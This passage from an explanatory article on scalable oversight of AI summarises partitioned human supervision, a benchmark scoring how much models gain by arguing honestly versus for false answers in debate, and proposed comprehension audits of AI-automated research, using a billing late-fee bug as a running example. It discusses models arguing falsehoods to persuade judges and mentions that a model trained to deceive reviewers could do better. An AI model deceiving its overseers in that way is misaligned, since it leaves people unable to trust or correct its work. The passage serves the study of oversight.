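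Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Experimenters could also vary how far the supervisors fall short of the experts, for example by giving reviewers an hour, ten minutes or one minute per function. If transfer worked equally well in all three cases, it would be more reasonable to expect it to work with a somewhat larger shortfall, though this would still be extrapolation.

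The objection is also weaker for a billing system than for safety research. Errors in software eventually show up in use, for example when a customer complains about a wrong fee, and the company can refund the money and correct the code. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about work where the first undetected error could be catastrophic. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is a security flaw, which an attacker may find before anyone reports it.

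Sometimes a group can score work that none of its members could judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance from labels that only rule an answer out. Suppose a model has to say which of five subsystems caused each of many faults, and a specialist in one subsystem can say only whether that one is innocent. If each innocent subsystem is equally likely to be the one ruled out, then

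accuracy = 1 − 4 × share of the model's answers that a specialist rules out

If specialists rule out 5% of the answers, the model is right 80% of the time, even though nobody identified the cause of any fault. The method would not help with the late-fee error, because the specialists in dates and in fees would each rule out their own part as the cause.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Another response is to test the method of oversight instead of the model. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the accuracy of the person judging a model's answers is the wrong measure. A judge who believes everything an honest model says will be highly accurate while providing no oversight at all. They measure how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth:

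agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when the model argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the model argues for that)

If a judge gives a true answer a probability of 0.8 and a false one 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers the same probability, so the difference is zero. In a code review, a model could defend a sound late-fee change to some reviewers and a change with a date error to others, and the experimenters would compare how readily each group approved.

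The team tested several methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five stronger models or model set-ups making the arguments. Honesty had the largest advantage in debate, where two models argue for opposite answers, and that advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. When a single model argued its case in conversation with the judge, honesty had a smaller advantage than when the judge ignored the model altogether, and there was no clear trend with persuasiveness.

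A trend like the one for debate is useful for extrapolation because it relates the quality of oversight to the strength of the model being overseen. But the models lied only because the experimenters told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive reviewers might be better at it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is not guaranteed to hold for superhuman models and that the methods may work only where right answers are known.

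### Stopping where understanding stops

A developer can also avoid relying on the extrapolation. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that AI companies halt a piece of work when the people responsible for it can't explain it. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a change to a training method, study it, and question the people behind it at short notice for up to about 90 minutes. Those people could use tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.

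The team behind a contribution would need to thoroughly understand its design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, but they wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Auditors would grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until someone showed that they understood it adequately, though the team could appeal. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits.

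Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on code review from 224 organisations that run open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with traces of AI use and by 54% on other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, so reviews seem to have become less thorough rather than less common, although fewer comments could also mean cleaner code.

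No company has yet piloted the audits, and their designers leave ordinary software engineering for later research. Such an audit would limit how much a billing company relies on transfer, but it wouldn't show whether transfer happened. Although it would catch a team that merged a forty-file change nobody had read, it could still pass a programmer who can explain every line of the late-fee code but doesn't know how British customers write dates.
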